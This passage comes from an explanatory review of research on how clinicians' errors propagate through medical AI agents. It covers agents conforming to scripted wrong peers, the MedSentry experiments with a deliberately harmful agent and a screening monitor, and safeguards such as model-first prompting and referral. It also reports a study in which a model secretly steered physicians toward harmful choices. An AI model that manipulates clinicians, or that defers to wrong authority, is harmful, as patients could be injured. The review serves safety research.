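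This could matter whenever one agent passes a person's remark to another. If a clinician asks, "Could this be pericarditis?" and the doctor agent tells the specialist "the working diagnosis is pericarditis," it removes the uncertainty that would have limited the remark's influence. The experiment did not test such a handover, but it suggests that dropping the few words that express doubt could increase that influence.

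Reasons also had an effect. The next table shows how often the agent adopted the wrong answer on difficult MedQA questions and on MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions.

| Scripted peers | MedQA (%) | MedMCQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with reasons specific to the case | 85 | 82 |
| Two, with generic reasons | 73 | 72 |
| One, with reasons specific to the case | 73 | 72 |

Removing either the second voice or the reasons lowered adoption by 10 to 12 points. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues conclude that only the second voice drives adoption, but their results fit a simpler account in which both matter about equally.

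The bottom row is the most relevant to a clinician's mistake, because a clinician usually speaks alone and talks about the patient. It also makes the 20 cases in which a single peer had no effect less reassuring, because that peer gave only an answer. However, the two experiments used different questions as well as different peer messages, so the gap between 0% and 73% cannot be attributed to the reasons alone.

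Agents also adopted wrong answers from sources other than their peers. When the input included a false flag from a supposed upstream screening system, adoption of the flagged answer rose by 22 to 53 points, depending on the model and the set of text questions. In a hospital, such a flag might come from triage software or a label assigned at admission. Agents were much less likely to follow their peers when instructed to review the other agents' answers critically.

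### Two radiologists and an X-ray

The effects were larger with images. On 35 chest X-rays, the agent answered a yes-or-no question about a finding after two peer radiologists had given the wrong answer. It gave the same wrong answer in 97% to 100% of these shared runs, compared with 40% to 46% of the runs in which it answered alone, a difference of at least 54 points. The 95% interval for the 54-point difference is 36 to 68 points, after accounting for the X-rays coming from only ten patients.

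The researchers had added small marks, such as a watermark, to these X-rays to test whether irrelevant features of an image also mislead agents. The marks seem to have contributed little to the spread of the error. On 183 X-rays from a different institution, the agent followed its peers in at least 99% of cases, and making the watermark three times as opaque did not increase the effect.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The agent had read all 183 of these X-rays correctly before the researchers added the watermark, but with the watermark it gave the wrong answer on its own in at least 40% of cases. An independent rerun of a related experiment produced different outcomes in about half of 417 cases. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues attribute the difference to a software change that altered the font of the added marks. If they are right, the agent's readings depended on details a radiologist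 would not notice.

A test without added marks avoids this problem. The researchers chose 150 X-rays in which a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, was visible, and asked the agent whether one was present. It answered correctly for 143 on its own. After two peers, presented as senior radiologists, gave the wrong answer, it got 92 wrong, including 85 it had answered correctly on its own. An incorrect flag from a screening system, without any peers, changed only one answer.

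It is unclear how much the peers' seniority contributed, because neither this experiment nor the one with intensive-care records repeated the same messages without the senior titles. Titles alone had only a modest effect on the single models described earlier, so most of the influence may have come from the agreement between the two peers.

### What goes wrong without a planted error?

Scripted errors cannot show how often agents mislead one another in ordinary discussions. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, addressed this with MedAgentAudit, a method for inspecting agents' exchanges without changing them. (This is a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who tested GPT-4o's response to titles and reasons.)

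The researchers ran six published multi-agent designs on six sets of medical questions, three with text and three with images. They tested each design with four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and used the same model for every agent in a team. With 100 questions for each combination of design, question set and model, this made 14,400 cases. About 1,900 of them involved no discussion, because one design sends simple questions to a single agent.

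An auditor agent then looked for ten kinds of failure that the researchers had identified in earlier transcripts. Eight of them are listed here.

| Failure | Audited cases affected (%) |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views without rechecking the evidence | 98.42 |
| An agent does not use the specialist knowledge its role calls for | 42.73 |
| The conclusion relies on an agent's role in place of evidence | 28.76 |
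| The system contradicts its own earlier conclusion | 18.53 |
| Agents state facts or image findings that the case does not support | 16.63 |
| Agents leave conflicting claims unresolved | 9.33 |
| The conclusion ignores contradictions among the supporting reasons | 5.48 |
| A wrong consensus overrides a correct minority | 5.11 |

The number of audited cases differs between rows because not every design has every step. For unsupported facts, the count was 2,071 of 12,451 cases.

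The most common failure is that agents repeat themselves. This happens in nearly every case, so it can't explain why some cases end badly, and an agent that was right at the start has good reason to repeat itself. But the repetition does suggest that a second or third agent's agreement is seldom based on a new assessment of the patient.

The 5.11% for overridden correct minorities is a share of all audited cases, including those in which every agent was right or every agent was wrong. Those cases have no correct minority to override, so when there is one, the chance that it is overridden must be higher than 5.11%. We can't tell from this figure how much higher.

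In one example, an agent acting as radiologist correctly saw enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but two other agents read them as normal and the system went with the majority. In another example, two specialists kept the same answer about a pelvic CT scan, but the agent that wrote the conclusion followed a third agent because it was labeled "Radiology". In both cases, no agent went back to the image to settle the dispute.

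Discussion can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In one case, an agent chose the right option for a pathology image but described a label in the picture as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on this description, and the team unanimously chose a wrong option. The error that spread was a false observation, so counting the agents' first answers would not have revealed it. A person who misreads an examination finding could introduce an error into a discussion in the same way.

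Some discussions did help. On a question about inserting breathing tubes in a helicopter, a reviewing agent changed the course of the discussion by pointing out that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two misplaced tubes.

Discussions appeared to get worse as they went on. The auditor found that a conclusion relied on an agent's role in 35.3% of first-round summaries and 68.75% of third-round summaries. The rate at which a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority rose from just under 4% in the first round to between 17% and 19% in later ones. Zhu, Gu and colleagues conclude that agents defer more to authority as the rounds continue. But several of these designs stop once the agents agree, so only the disputes that are hardest to settle reach the later rounds, which may partly explain the rising rates.

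The auditor also makes mistakes. In a validation sample, a majority of physicians rejected 48 of the 200 failures it had reported and found six failures among the 200 steps it had passed. A case is counted if the auditor reports a failure at even one step, so a longer discussion is more likely to be counted because of a false alarm. The percentages for failures that the auditor checked at many steps are therefore probably too high.

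The ten categories do not separate errors that agents make independently from errors they copy from each other. If three agents on the same model repeat a wrong view, each may have reached it alone, or two may have copied the first. Telling these cases apart would require comparing each agent's later answers with its first one, or asking the agent again without the discussion.

### One harmful agent in four topologies

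How far an error spreads should also depend on which agents can message which others. Chen and colleagues tested this in MedSentry by replacing one of five agents with a deliberately harmful one in each of four topologies: a layered chain, a shared pool, a centralized team with a leader, and a decentralized network. All the agents ran on GPT-4o and received requests meant to draw out dangerous or unethical medical answers. Another model scored the replies from 0 to 90 against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

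The next table averages the scores for the first 100 tokens (words or parts of words) of each reply and for the complete reply. The last column shows the results with a defence against the harmful agent active.

| Topology | All agents normal | One harmful agent | Harmful agent and defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | 76.0 | 69.1 | 76.0 |
| Centralized | 75.9 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Layered | 78.1 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
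| Decentralized | 82.3 | 80.2 | 81.6 |

The shared pool's safety score fell the most, probably because every agent reads what the harmful agent writes there. The decentralized network's score fell the least. These scores measure the safety of replies to harmful requests, so a seven-point drop does not mean seven more wrong diagnoses in 100.

More rounds of discussion made the centralized team much more vulnerable. The harmful agent lowered the team's score for the first 100 tokens by 6.0% after one round and by 17.2% after three, while the decentralized network's losses stayed at 2% to 3%. This is a concern for clinical systems in which a doctor agent makes the final decision, because they resemble the centralized team. Larger teams did better, with the shared pool's loss falling from 13.2% with three agents to 8.8% with six, perhaps because the one harmful agent made up a smaller share of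 the team.

The defence is a monitoring agent. It screens the others with a ten-item questionnaire about manipulative and antisocial traits, checks the messages of any suspicious agent for signs such as fabricated data, and blocks that agent if it finds them. According to the table, this restored all of the shared pool's lost points and about a third of the layered team's. (The text of the paper puts the shared pool 2.4% below its starting score, which does not match the paper's own table of baselines.)

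A mistaken clinician would probably pass this screening, since they don't intend harm or fabricate anything. Blocking them would also be the wrong remedy, because they may be right about many later patients.

More connections between agents can help or hurt. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes. They varied how many other agents' answers each agent could see and how much weight it gave its own judgment. When GPT-4o agents gave their own judgment fairly high weight and each saw two others' answers, they took an average of 5.1 rounds to agree and were right 79% of the time. When each saw all six others' answers, they took 3.4 rounds and were right 85% of the time.

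Han and colleagues still warn that dense connections raise the risk of agents converging on a wrong answer with high confidence. Faster agreement could plausibly cause this in some cases even while average accuracy rises, because agents have less time to object to an early wrong majority. In the fully connected group, accuracy was 74% when agents gave their own judgment no weight, 85% when they gave it fairly high weight, and 80% when they gave their neighbours' judgments none. Considering other agents' judgments seemed to help as long as agents did not abandon their own. However, the reported standard errors are as large as nine percentage points, so the exact ranking may not hold. The agents were also checking news claims, which is very different from diagnosing patients.

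### Can a scripted peer stand in for a mistaken clinician?

Only in part, because some of the differences make the experiments too pessimistic and others make them too optimistic.

Two peers who independently give the same wrong answer are a harsher test than one mistaken clinician, but a clinician could indirectly produce the same situation. If the doctor agent adopts the clinician's suggestion and the specialist then agrees with the doctor agent, a third agent sees two agents agree and may not know that both opinions came from one remark. The experiments make each step plausible, but none follows a single suggestion through the whole sequence.

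The content of the error matters too. In the simplest text experiments, the scripted peers gave arbitrary wrong answers, which are probably less persuasive than a clinician's plausible mistakes. MedSentry's harmful agent is probably more disruptive than a mistaken clinician because it tries to corrupt the discussion.

A clinician may also have information that the agents lack. For example, a physician who has examined the patient may have felt a rigid abdomen that nobody recorded, so some deference to the physician is sensible. In the X-ray experiments, by contrast, the agent and its peers had the same image, so the agent had little reason to trust their readings over its own.

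Scripted peers also can't respond to objections. If an agent objects that the electrocardiogram does not fit acid reflux, a real physician may look again and withdraw the suggestion, or may defend it with better arguments. None of these experiments presented the same message once as a human's and once as another agent's, so they don't show whether agents respond differently to people than to other agents.

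Physicians took part in MedAgentAudit only as judges of the transcripts. Zhu, Gu and colleagues say that other settings, including systems that interact with clinicians, may reveal further failures. In Everett and colleagues' trial, each physician consulted a single AI system, so there was no second agent to catch or repeat the physician's mistakes.

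## Which design changes limit the damage without losing good advice?

The easiest change with good evidence is to tell the model that the clinician may be unsure. In tests of three models, this restored correct diagnoses that misleading notes had pushed off the model's list, and expert notes still helped. Asking the model for its answer before it reads the clinician's takes little more effort. Systems that refer doubtful cases to a person can catch most wrong answers, but they also refer many right ones.

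Evaluating a safeguard requires measuring both the harm it removes and the good advice it discards. A system that ignored clinicians would never repeat their mistakes, but it would also lose the 20-point gain that expert notes brought in the tests of single models. MedSentry's defence, which blocks a suspicious agent, also loses good advice if that agent is usually right. Many researchers report only the reduction in harm. Most of them also tested their safeguards on errors from the models themselves or from scripted agents, so it is less clear how well the safeguards would handle a clinician's mistake.

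### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested two prompt changes meant to reduce content steering. One put a statement of doubt, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", before the clinician's note. The other added a statement to the model's standing instructions that the user was an inexperienced clinician. They tested each change alone and both together on the same 61 cases, with GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

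Before these changes, misleading notes lowered the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis by about 10 points for GPT-5, 2.9 points for Gemini (from 76.6% to 73.7%) and 3.2 points for Claude (from 70.5% to 67.3%). All three versions of the prompt eliminated this drop for GPT-5 and Gemini. Claude's share rose to 73.0% with the statement of doubt and 73.6% with both changes. None of the versions reduced the large gain from expert notes.

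The prompts improved the ranking less. With misleading notes, the share of lists that put the correct diagnosis first barely rose for GPT-5 and Gemini. For Claude, it rose from 35.9% to between 40.3% and 43.0%. A physician who reads the whole list would therefore benefit more than one who looks only at the first diagnosis.

The next table shows how often the three models adopted harmful recommendations from the misleading notes, with the results pooled.

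| Likely harm | At least once in 20 runs, original prompt (%) | Same, changed prompts (%) | In most runs, original prompt (%) | Same, changed prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 53.1 | 20.7 | 23.2 | 2.8 |
| Moderate | 53.5 | 19.0 | 24.2 | 1.2 |
| Severe | 31.1 | 23.5 | 7.7 | 0.5 |
| Death | 29.6 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

The changed prompts helped least with the most dangerous recommendations, mainly because of GPT-5. With the original prompt, GPT-5 adopted 11 of the 27 potentially fatal recommendations at least once. With the changed prompts, it adopted between 10 and 14, so one version made the result worse. For severe recommendations, it adopted 29 of 61 with the original prompt and between 24 and 29 with the changed ones. The numbers are too small to show that a statement of doubt about the clinician does harm, but a hospital couldn't rely on one for protection. GPT-5 may also propose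 some of these steps on its own, and such a statement wouldn't prevent that.

How much good advice these changes lose is only partly known. Lopez and colleagues measured how the prompts affected diagnoses and harmful recommendations. They did not measure the effect on the experts' *helpful* recommendations, although a model that copies less from a bad plan may also copy less from a good one.

One suggestion is for software to ask clinicians to flag their doubts and pass these on to the model. This would help when clinicians know they are unsure, but a clinician who is confidently mistaken would flag nothing. In the experiment, the statement of doubt came before every note, and it did little damage when the note came from an expert. A hospital could therefore consider adding a similar statement to all notes. In a multi-agent system, the doctor agent would also have to repeat the doubt when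 it passes the note on.

### Asking the model first

Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for models that defer readily. The model lists its diagnoses before the clinician enters any reasoning, so it can't copy that reasoning.

The GPT-4o results strongly support asking the model for its list of diagnoses before showing it the physician's notes. Notes that omitted the correct diagnosis cut the share of GPT-4o's lists that included it by more than half, so asking the model first should more than double the chance of catching a diagnosis the physician missed. If the physician keeps both lists, this doesn't lose any correct diagnosis they had already thought of.

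The benefit is much smaller for models that resist steering, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning.

The clinician's reasoning can still be useful, so the model should see it after giving its first answer and then answer again. This requires one extra call. Keeping the first answer also lets a reviewer see what changed after the model read the note. In a team, each agent could record its own diagnosis before any of them sees the clinician's suggestion.

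Having the model answer before the clinician protects only the model's first answer. Once a clinician argues with it, GPT-4o abandons nearly every correct diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues warn that any step that combines human and machine reasoning risks anchoring one to the other. The physician may also anchor on the model's list. To avoid this, the physician can write down an opinion before reading the list, as long as the model doesn't see that opinion.

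Keeping the first answer independent also means leaving clinicians' opinions out of the typed findings and the medical record that the model reads.

### Keeping only what the model repeats

Lopez and colleagues also filtered the output by keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half of a case's 20 runs, since many bad recommendations appeared in only some of the runs.

On average across the 21 model settings, the models repeated 32.1% of potentially fatal recommendations without the filter and 5.3% with it. The rate also fell from 41.0% to 9.7% for severe recommendations, from 54.6% to 23.0% for moderate ones and from 58.4% to 21.8% for mild ones. The filter kept 73.1% of the experts' helpful recommendations and removed 20.5%. The remaining 6.4% had presumably not appeared in any run.

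The 32.1% figure overstates how useful the filter would be in practice, because it counts recommendations that appeared even once in 20 runs, and a physician would normally see only one run. For example, the misleading note for the patient with pernicious anemia recommended high-dose steroids. The table shows how likely this recommendation is to reach the physician, assuming that the runs are independent.

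| Share of runs that recommend steroids (%) | Appears in a single run (%) | Appears at least once in 20 (%) | Passes the filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 87.8 | below 0.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 99.9 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50 | above 99.9 | 41.2 |
| 70 | 70 | above 99.9 | 95.2 |

If the model recommends steroids in 10% of its runs, the filter lowers the physician's risk of seeing the recommendation from 10% to almost nothing, but if the model recommends them in 70% of its runs, the filter raises the risk from 70% to 95%. The filter measures how often a recommendation appears, not whether it is safe. All 20 runs use the same misleading note, so a model that consistently defers to it will consistently repeat the mistake. Even with the filter, GPT-4o passed eight of the 27 potentially fatal recommendations to the physician and Llama 3.3 passed nine, while 10 of the 21 settings passed none.

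The same calculation applies to good advice. If a model recommends the right test for a rare disease in 30% of its runs, the filter will remove that recommendation more than 98% of the time. Showing such recommendations separately, with the number of runs in which they appeared, would preserve them. Combining the filter with the changed prompts also looks promising, because with those prompts few harmful recommendations appeared in most runs (see the last column of the earlier table). However, 20 runs cost roughly 20 times as much as one.

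### Letting agents disagree

Agents are less likely to adopt their peers' wrong answers when they are told to review those answers critically. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues tested this instruction on 120 difficult MedQA questions, and the share of cases in which the agent adopted its peers' wrong answer fell from 64% without it to 12% with it. The effect was smaller on MedMCQA questions (74% to 28%) and on questions about chest X-ray reports (72% to 37%). On the MedQA questions, a simple warning that peers may be wrong reduced the share to 37%.

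The peers in this comparison were always wrong, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show how often a critical agent would also reject a correct peer.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues came closer to measuring this drawback with a monitor they call a referee. After the discussion, the referee asks the agent the same question again in private, without showing it the other answers. It flags the agent's original answer if that answer agreed with its peers but the private one differs. On MedQA, the referee flagged all 15 wrong answers the agent had adopted, although the design of the text experiments guarantees this.

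When the researchers repeated the discussions with peers who gave the *correct* answer, the referee raised seven false alarms. In each case, the agent was wrong on its own and the peers had corrected it. The referee can detect that others changed the agent's answer, but not whether they improved it. A flag should therefore prompt someone to check the case rather than make the system automatically return to the agent's private answer.

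The researchers also tried a judge, a model that only read the discussion. On MedQA it caught 93% of the adopted errors and raised no false alarms. On 35 chest X-rays, however, the judge wrongly flagged 94% of the cases in which the agent had not adopted an error, while the referee wrongly flagged 13% of them and caught 79% of the adopted errors. The referee requires only one extra answer per case, but like the model-first workflow it needs a version of the case without the other opinions.

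### Do critics help?

Adding an agent whose job is to find fault has not worked reliably. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) tested a physician agent that ran on a hospital's own computers, questioned a simulated patient and ordered tests. They then added a critic that challenged the agent's list of possible diagnoses. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it, though the critic may have helped somewhat with pneumonia.

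The effect also depends on the model. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) measured how often a system picked exactly the correct diagnoses for 2,000 hospital records, each with a set of correct and incorrect candidates. Adding a devil's advocate, an agent that challenges the first answer, raised this share from 44.3% to 57.2% with Llama 3.1 and from 49.6% to 65.5% with Gemma 3. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it lowered the share from 60.5% to 47.5%. A critic that must object to every answer will sometimes lead the system to reject a correct one.

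Lu and colleagues propose a different arrangement called CAMP. An attending-physician agent first gives its own view, then chooses three specialist agents to suit the case. For each candidate diagnosis, every specialist votes to keep it, votes to refuse it, or abstains, and quotes the evidence for its vote. If those who vote all agree and outnumber those who abstain, their verdict stands. If most abstain, the attending agent's first view is used. If the specialists disagree, the attending agent reads their arguments and decides, and can overrule the majority.

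Letting agents abstain keeps them from appearing to have expertise they lack. In one case, an addiction specialist agent had to assess a narrowed carotid artery, which it had no basis for judging. The attending agent also accepted some correct diagnoses that most specialists had rejected, because the minority had quoted better evidence. With three of the four models, CAMP had the best overall scores in the comparison. With GPT-OSS-20B, it picked exactly the right diagnoses for 63.2% of patients, compared with 60.5% for the single agent.

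An arbiter that weighs arguments may still be vulnerable to a mistaken clinician who argues well, as GPT-4o was when a fictional clinician gave it invented reasons. CAMP's requirement to quote the record should help, but an accurate quotation may not support the diagnosis.

### Changing the evidence to test the diagnosis

A more direct check is to ask whether the diagnosis would change if a finding were different. Medical teachers use this question to keep students from clinging to a first impression. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds it into a team of specialist agents.

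Each specialist identifies the findings that support its diagnosis, then edits the case. It can negate, remove, replace, weaken or intensify a finding, or insert a new one. The system compares the probability that the model gives the diagnosis before and after the edit:

$$\Delta P = P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{edited}}$$

Suppose the man with the heart attack has burning pain after meals, and an agent gives acid reflux a probability of 0.6 (the numbers here are invented). If removing the burning pain from the case lowers this to 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the diagnosis depends heavily on that symptom. If changing the raised troponin to normal leaves the probability at 0.6, the agent has ignored the most important result in the case. The specialists see these gaps during their discussion, and a judge agent makes the final decision.

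In one of the study's cases, a patient had fluid in the lungs after surgery for a brain hemorrhage. The lung specialist agent first diagnosed acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. After seeing the edited cases and the other specialists' comments about the brain injury, it correctly changed its diagnosis to neurogenic pulmonary edema, in which the brain injury causes the fluid.

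The system had the best average accuracy with all seven models the researchers tested. The gain over ordinary step-by-step prompting was 13.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B but only 2.2 for m1, a small medical model. During discussion, specialists changed more diagnoses from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Without the edited cases, correct diagnoses in a sample of 30 fell from 13 (43.3%) to seven (23.3%). If six correct diagnoses were lost and none gained, a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in 32. If eight were lost and two gained, it would occur one time in nine.

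The study by You and colleagues did not add a mistaken clinician, but a similar edit could test for one. The system could delete the clinician's remark, ask again and show how much the diagnosis depended on it. The method would also help with a misread examination. It can show that the diagnosis depends on the reported finding, so someone knows what to re-examine, though it can't reveal that the finding is false.

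The main practical obstacle is that the system needs the probabilities a model assigns to its words, which many commercial providers do not disclose. Each edit also requires at least one more call to the model. The three test sets contained only 80 to 100 cases each.

### Challenging a unanimous answer

Examining dissent cannot catch an error that every agent shares. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often such errors occur in a system that draws eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, and searches medical texts for more evidence if the answers differ. On MedQA, all eight answers matched immediately on 746 questions (59%), and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the immediately unanimous answers were wrong.

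A method called ProbeGuard searches for evidence against the consensus. The model first writes two to four search queries for evidence that might support other answers, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. The system then asks the model the question eight more times, giving it the documents and instructing it to change the answer only if the evidence warrants it. The keep rate is the share of answers that stay the same.

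In one case, a patient who has been in hospital for a week after a stroke develops pneumonia. All eight answers first named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause outside hospitals, even though the question included the decisive clue, the week in hospital. The queries then focused on infections caught in hospital, and with the retrieved documents all eight answers changed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was correct.

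However, most wrong answers did not change when challenged. On MedQA, the majority changed its answer in 14.0% of the cases where it was wrong and 4.2% of the cases where it was right. These were about 14 wrong consensuses and 27 correct ones, so most changes were away from a correct answer. The documents seem to cause the difference, because the instruction alone changed no majority and irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones.

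Because the challenge is a weak signal on its own, Wang and colleagues combine the keep rate with a measure of whether the eight explanations support one another. They then use questions with known answers to decide how high the combined score must be before the system may answer. For each possible cutoff, they count the questions above it, $n$, and the errors among them, $E$. They calculate how likely it is that a system with the highest acceptable error rate, $\alpha$, would make so few errors:

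$$p = \Pr[\text{Binomial}(n, \alpha) \le E]$$

A cutoff passes if this probability is at most 0.00125, which is strict because the method tries 40 cutoffs. The system uses the most permissive cutoff that passes and refers all other cases to a clinician. To certify an error rate of at most 15%, a hospital would need at least 42 test questions above the cutoff with no errors, and to certify at most 5%, it would need at least 131.

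With an error limit of 15%, the system answered 55.3% of the unanimous MedQA questions and was wrong on 9.0% of those. But the unanimous answers already met that limit without any referrals, since only 13.4% of them were wrong. With a stricter limit of 10%, the method could not certify any answers until the researchers added more calibration questions. It then answered 21.9% of the unanimous questions, with an error rate of 6.5%.

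An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one specialty. With the 15% limit, the system was still wrong on 19.1% of the emergency medicine questions it answered, though this figure comes from only 42 unanimous questions. The challenge adds a median of 114 seconds to the 72 seconds needed for the original answer.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Conformal prediction takes a different approach to referral. It replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones, and the size of the set determines who decides. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied it to debates among three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. (This is a different team from the one behind ProbeGuard.)

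After four rounds of debate, three models each give every possible answer a probability, and the system averages the three. The researchers use earlier questions with known answers to choose a threshold that the correct answer's average probability reached about 95% of the time. For a new question, the system keeps every answer that reaches this threshold. If only one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person receives the question with those answers. If none remain, the question goes to a full review.

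For health questions, the threshold was only 0.8%, so the system would act alone only if every other answer had an average probability below that. If two models gave an alternative a 0% chance and the third gave it 3%, the average would be 1% and the case would go to a person.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style collection covering mathematics, law, health and five other subjects. The three models reached a wrong consensus on 586 of 4,158 questions. The method flagged 81.9% of these wrong consensuses, but also 31.9% of the correct ones. On the health questions, which are closest to medicine, it flagged 59 of 67 wrong consensuses and 232 of 335 correct ones, so about four in five of these referrals were unnecessary.

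Simpler rules did about as well as conformal prediction. When the system referred every question whose leading answer had a probability below 95%, it flagged 79.4% of the wrong consensuses and 26.8% of the correct ones. Conformal prediction adds a list of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain the correct one at least 95% of the time on average. When only one answer remains on the list, it may be right less than 95% of the time. The guarantee also holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases and the debate runs the same way, so it no longer applies if a hospital calibrates the system without clinicians' suggestions and then allows them. Each question takes 12 calls to the models.

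Zhang and colleagues used a simpler signal, whether their physician agent reaches the same diagnosis in five separate runs. They tested it on 551 cases from hospital records, covering seven diseases. 49.4% of the cases had a consistency score of at least 0.90, and the agent diagnosed 98.9% of those correctly. The paper's counts imply that the excluded cases contained about 49 of the agent's 52 errors and 230 of its 499 correct diagnoses.

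The next table compares the errors each method refers with the correct answers it refers unnecessarily. The figures for consistency and ProbeGuard are estimates from the published results.

| Method and test cases | Wrong answers referred (%) | Right answers referred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency over five runs, hospital cases | 94 | 46 |
| ProbeGuard with a 15% limit, unanimous MedQA answers | 63 | 42 |
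| Conformal prediction, unanimous health answers | 88 | 69 |
| Conformal prediction, unanimous answers in all eight subjects | 82 | 32 |

The methods can't be ranked because they were tested on tasks and models that differ too much. ProbeGuard's test was also harder, since it used a much smaller model and only questions where all eight first answers agreed. Each method sent at least three in ten correct answers to a person. This may be acceptable in a clinic where a physician would review every case anyway, but it leaves little of the time savings a hospital might expect from automation.

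A clinician's mistake could also weaken all these signals. If a misleading note leads every run or every agent to the same wrong diagnosis, the answers will look consistent and the probabilities will concentrate on one option. A hospital could reduce this problem by measuring consistency before the agents see the clinician's opinion, then referring the case if the opinion changes the answer. The referral should go to a second clinician where possible, because the first already believes the opinion.

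## Do physicians notice when the system is wrong?

Physicians often do not notice when the system is wrong. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), a model secretly steered 225 physicians towards harmful choices. They made such choices at 49% of the targeted decision points, and only two physicians reported suspecting manipulation. Physicians resist ordinary errors better but still accept many of them. People and models can be more accurate together than apart, provided that each produces an answer before seeing the other's.

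Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Many clinical systems depend on a physician to approve the final diagnosis, so this tendency affects how many of the agents' errors reach the patient.

### How a mistake returns as a second opinion

Suppose the physician treating the man with the heart attack suspects acid reflux and types this into the system. The doctor agent moves reflux to the top of its list and the specialist agent agrees. The physician reads the result as a second opinion, feels more certain and sends the man home without repeating the troponin test.

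The system did not cause the original mistake, but it did harm by failing to correct it and by making the physician less likely to look for another explanation. A colleague who takes over the next shift may be misled too, because the record now appears to contain two opinions in favor of reflux.

None of the studies discussed here follows a mistaken idea through the whole loop. Lopez and colleagues measured the first half, in which a clinician's notes steer the model's content. The trials described below measure the second half, in which a physician receives wrong advice, but the error came from the researchers or the model. Multiplying the two effects would not give the loop's overall effect, because physicians probably find it harder to question advice that agrees with what they already believe.

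Everett and colleagues came closest to answering this question, because their trial has data on both how physicians' answers affected the system and how physicians responded to its output. The system's lists of diagnoses overlapped with the physicians' much more often when the physicians answered first. Those physicians could then revise their answers. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in the rest, many of which already had full marks. Of these physicians, 97% agreed that the system's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list of diagnoses.

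Physicians who saw the system's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although total scores did not differ significantly between the groups. This difference would be expected from the loop, since a system that has not read the physician's opinion has more to add. But the system alone also scored higher than unaided physicians, so those who saw its answer first may simply have copied good advice. The paper reports the overlap and the scores separately, so it does not show whether the physicians whom the system echoed were the ones who stayed wrong.

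### What wrong advice does to a diagnosis

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest trial of ordinary errors, which took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and let them consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

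Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the answers. The group with flawed recommendations averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with accurate ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases with flawed recommendations and 90.5% with accurate ones.

These averages include three cases in which both groups received accurate advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss was probably larger among physicians who read the advice.

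However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from physicians missing out on correct advice rather than from the errors misleading them. The sample is also small. The results cover 44 participants, while the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.

An older experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI advice. It asked 457 clinicians to identify the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Unaided, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When images highlighting what the model had relied on were added, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level. The experiment shows that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than no advice,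 although this model classified images and could not converse.

### When the outcomes contradict the system

A physician who misses an error at first might still learn from what happens to the patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

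The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| Experiment and label | Patients treated (%) | Mean rating | Correct rating |
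|---|---|---|---|
| First, highly sensitive | 89.3 | 69.5 | 50 |
| First, less sensitive | 55.7 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second, highly sensitive | 78.3 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Second, less sensitive | 36.8 | 47.2 | 0 |

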